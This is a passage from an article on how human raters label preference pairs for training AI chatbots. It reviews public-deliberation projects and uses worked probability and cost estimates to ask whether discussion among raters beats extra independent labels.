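| Project | Who took part | Did they discuss with each other? | What came out | Evidence on stability or transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues | 30 people at one university | No, each talked to a chatbot | A reward model for each person | None |
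| Bergman and colleagues | 44 people from four US communities | Yes, for 90 minutes | Rules for chatbots | Not among its aims |
| Stanford and Meta | About 1,500 people in four countries | Yes | Opinions on proposals | Change of opinion, not repeat answers |
| Huang and colleagues | About 1,000 Americans | No, they voted on statements | A constitution and a trained model | Votes can't show cycles |
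| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | No, they read AI-written stories | A ranking of values | One small cycle in a sparse graph |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No discussion described | Changes to the Model Spec | Rankings can't show cycles |

### Do raters judge better after talking?

A direct test would have some raters discuss a pair of replies before choosing and others choose alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, asks in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, whether such discussion would improve training. It also asks whether extra time to reflect is worth collecting fewer labels, and whether developers should pool several raters' answers, perhaps giving more weight to confident ones. In the 2026 paper *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five weaknesses in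 human supervision, including that people disagree about values and that their judgments shift with context. They call the cognitive and social side of these judgments "strikingly under-examined".

The agenda assumes that every output has a true quality that is discoverable in principle. This assumption suits code and many factual answers. For a choice between an honest reply and a comforting one, a trial would need another measure of success, such as whether raters still make the same choice two weeks later. The agenda also suggests that people should make very easy and very hard choices quickly and save their time for those in between. If so, a long discussion of two incomparable replies would be a poor use of money.

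Researchers have tried discussion among people who do other kinds of labelling. In 2018, Schaekermann and colleagues had crowd workers discuss cases they had classified differently, to learn which disagreements discussion can resolve. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) studied three-person groups and scored their messages for relevance and seven aspects of quality. High scores don't guarantee a good label, since three people can have a polite, relevant discussion and still all prefer the longer reply.

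Most of the recent trials replace people with AI models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three models rated academic papers, discussed them, agreed on a rating and then rated each paper again separately. The second ratings were closer than the first to human experts' verdicts. All 600 discussions ended in agreement, which would be worrying on a question of values, where some groups ought to remain divided.

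Agreement can also rise while errors remain. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) had several AI models grade students' spoken exams. After the models saw one another's arguments, they agreed perfectly on 74% of grades in one class, up from 29%, and on 86% in another, up from 49%. But models that had graded more generously or more strictly than the others still did so afterwards, by a smaller margin.

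Discussion seems to help most when the members of a group make different mistakes. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested groups of three AI forecasters on 202 questions about future events. Mixed groups became more accurate after they exchanged views, but groups of identical models didn't. Human raters are never identical, but a company makes them more alike when it hires people who agree with its staff and trains them on the same guidelines.

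### What a discussion has to beat

The money for a discussion could buy more labels instead. Suppose each rater picks the better reply 65% of the time, and five raters judge a pair independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which happens

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ = 76%

of the time. A discussion that costs as much as five labels must therefore find the better reply more than 76% of the time. This is a generous comparison, because it gives five people only as long to talk as one person needs to label a pair. If they talk for five times as long, the same money would buy 25 labels, and the majority of 25 is right 94% of the time.

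These figures assume that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that raters share a preference for longer replies. In the 30% of pairs where the worse reply is longer, each rater is right only 30% of the time, and on the other pairs each is right 80% of the time. A single rater is still right 65% of the time overall, but a majority vote now improves accuracy much less.

| Labels per pair | Separate mistakes | Shared taste for length |
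|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 76% | 71% |
| 25 | 94% | 70% |

When raters share a bias toward longer replies, adding votes soon stops helping, because large majorities are reliably wrong on the pairs where length misleads people. Discussion can work even if only one rater picks the better reply, provided that rater persuades the others. On a pair where length misleads people, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five raters picks the better reply. If that rater always convinced the others, the group would be right on 95% of all pairs. If the group always followed its majority, it would be right on 71%, the same as a vote. A rater who can point to a factual error has a good chance of persuading the others, but it is harder to argue people out of a preference for length, especially if nobody notices it.

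Developers usually do better to spread five labels over five pairs than to put them all on one, because a reward model learns patterns that hold across many pairs. When each pair reveals only a little about the pattern, a label that is right with probability a is worth about (2a − 1)² as much as a perfect one. If each label is right 65% of the time, five labels on five pairs are worth 5 × 0.09, or 0.45 of a perfect label, compared with 0.28 for the majority verdict of five labels on one pair. By this measure, a discussion that takes the place of five labels has to be right about 84% of the time to match labeling five pairs.

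Developers also have to decide what to record after a discussion. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A, and groups of five always adopt their majority's view. About 68% of groups will then choose A. If the developer records only the groups' verdicts, the score gap grows from 0.41 to 0.77. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to write either reply would end up writing A about 2,100 times as often as B, compared with 58 times without the discussions. This happens even though nobody in the example has changed her mind for a good reason. Asking each rater for a private answer after the discussion, as deliberative polls do, would at least let those who still prefer B say so.

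### From principles to thousands of comparisons

Having raters discuss every pair would be too expensive for most developers. Five raters who spend five minutes on each of 10,000 pairs would work for about 4,200 hours. At the $75 an hour that Bergman and colleagues paid, that would cost about $313,000, compared with $5,000 for single labels at $0.50 each. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred people. They want AI to prompt people to reflect, summarise what they say and moderate their discussions. This would make it cheap to add participants, but raters would still have to spend time thinking and talking. They also warn that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority views, and that AI models can flatter people instead of challenging them.

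The alternative is for a group to deliberate about principles and for human raters or a language model to apply them. Collective Constitutional AI used a language model, which could compare as many replies as the developer could afford to generate. Either way, a short list of principles leaves many decisions to whoever applies it. If the public asks for both honesty and kindness, the AI judge decides which matters more to the dog's owner, and it may decide the same way thousands of times. The labels would then look very consistent, but the consistency would come from the judge. OpenAI describes a similar problem with the model that ranked replies by its Spec, because the results depend on how the model interprets the document.

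More specific instructions leave less for the judge to decide. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), the public says what it wants and experts write rules to achieve it. OpenAI's CoVal dataset contains scoring criteria that members of the public wrote for individual prompts. For the question about the dog, such criteria might require a truthful answer in the first sentence and reassurance after it, which resolves a conflict that the words "honest" and "kind" leave open. But criteria for one prompt may not suit the next, so a reward model still has to infer how they apply to prompts that nobody has discussed.

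A developer could also use deliberation to test a reward model trained on ordinary labels. Sixty prompts with three replies each would give 180 pairs. Having five people discuss each pair for five minutes would take 75 hours of raters' time and cost about $5,600 at the same rate, roughly as much as the 10,000 single labels. If the reward model agreed with the majority of the raters' private answers on 70% of the pairs, the margin of error would be about 7 points, or somewhat more because pairs from the same prompt overlap. Because raters would compare every pair of replies to each prompt, their answers could also reveal cycles. Repeating some pairs two weeks later would test whether the preferences are stable.
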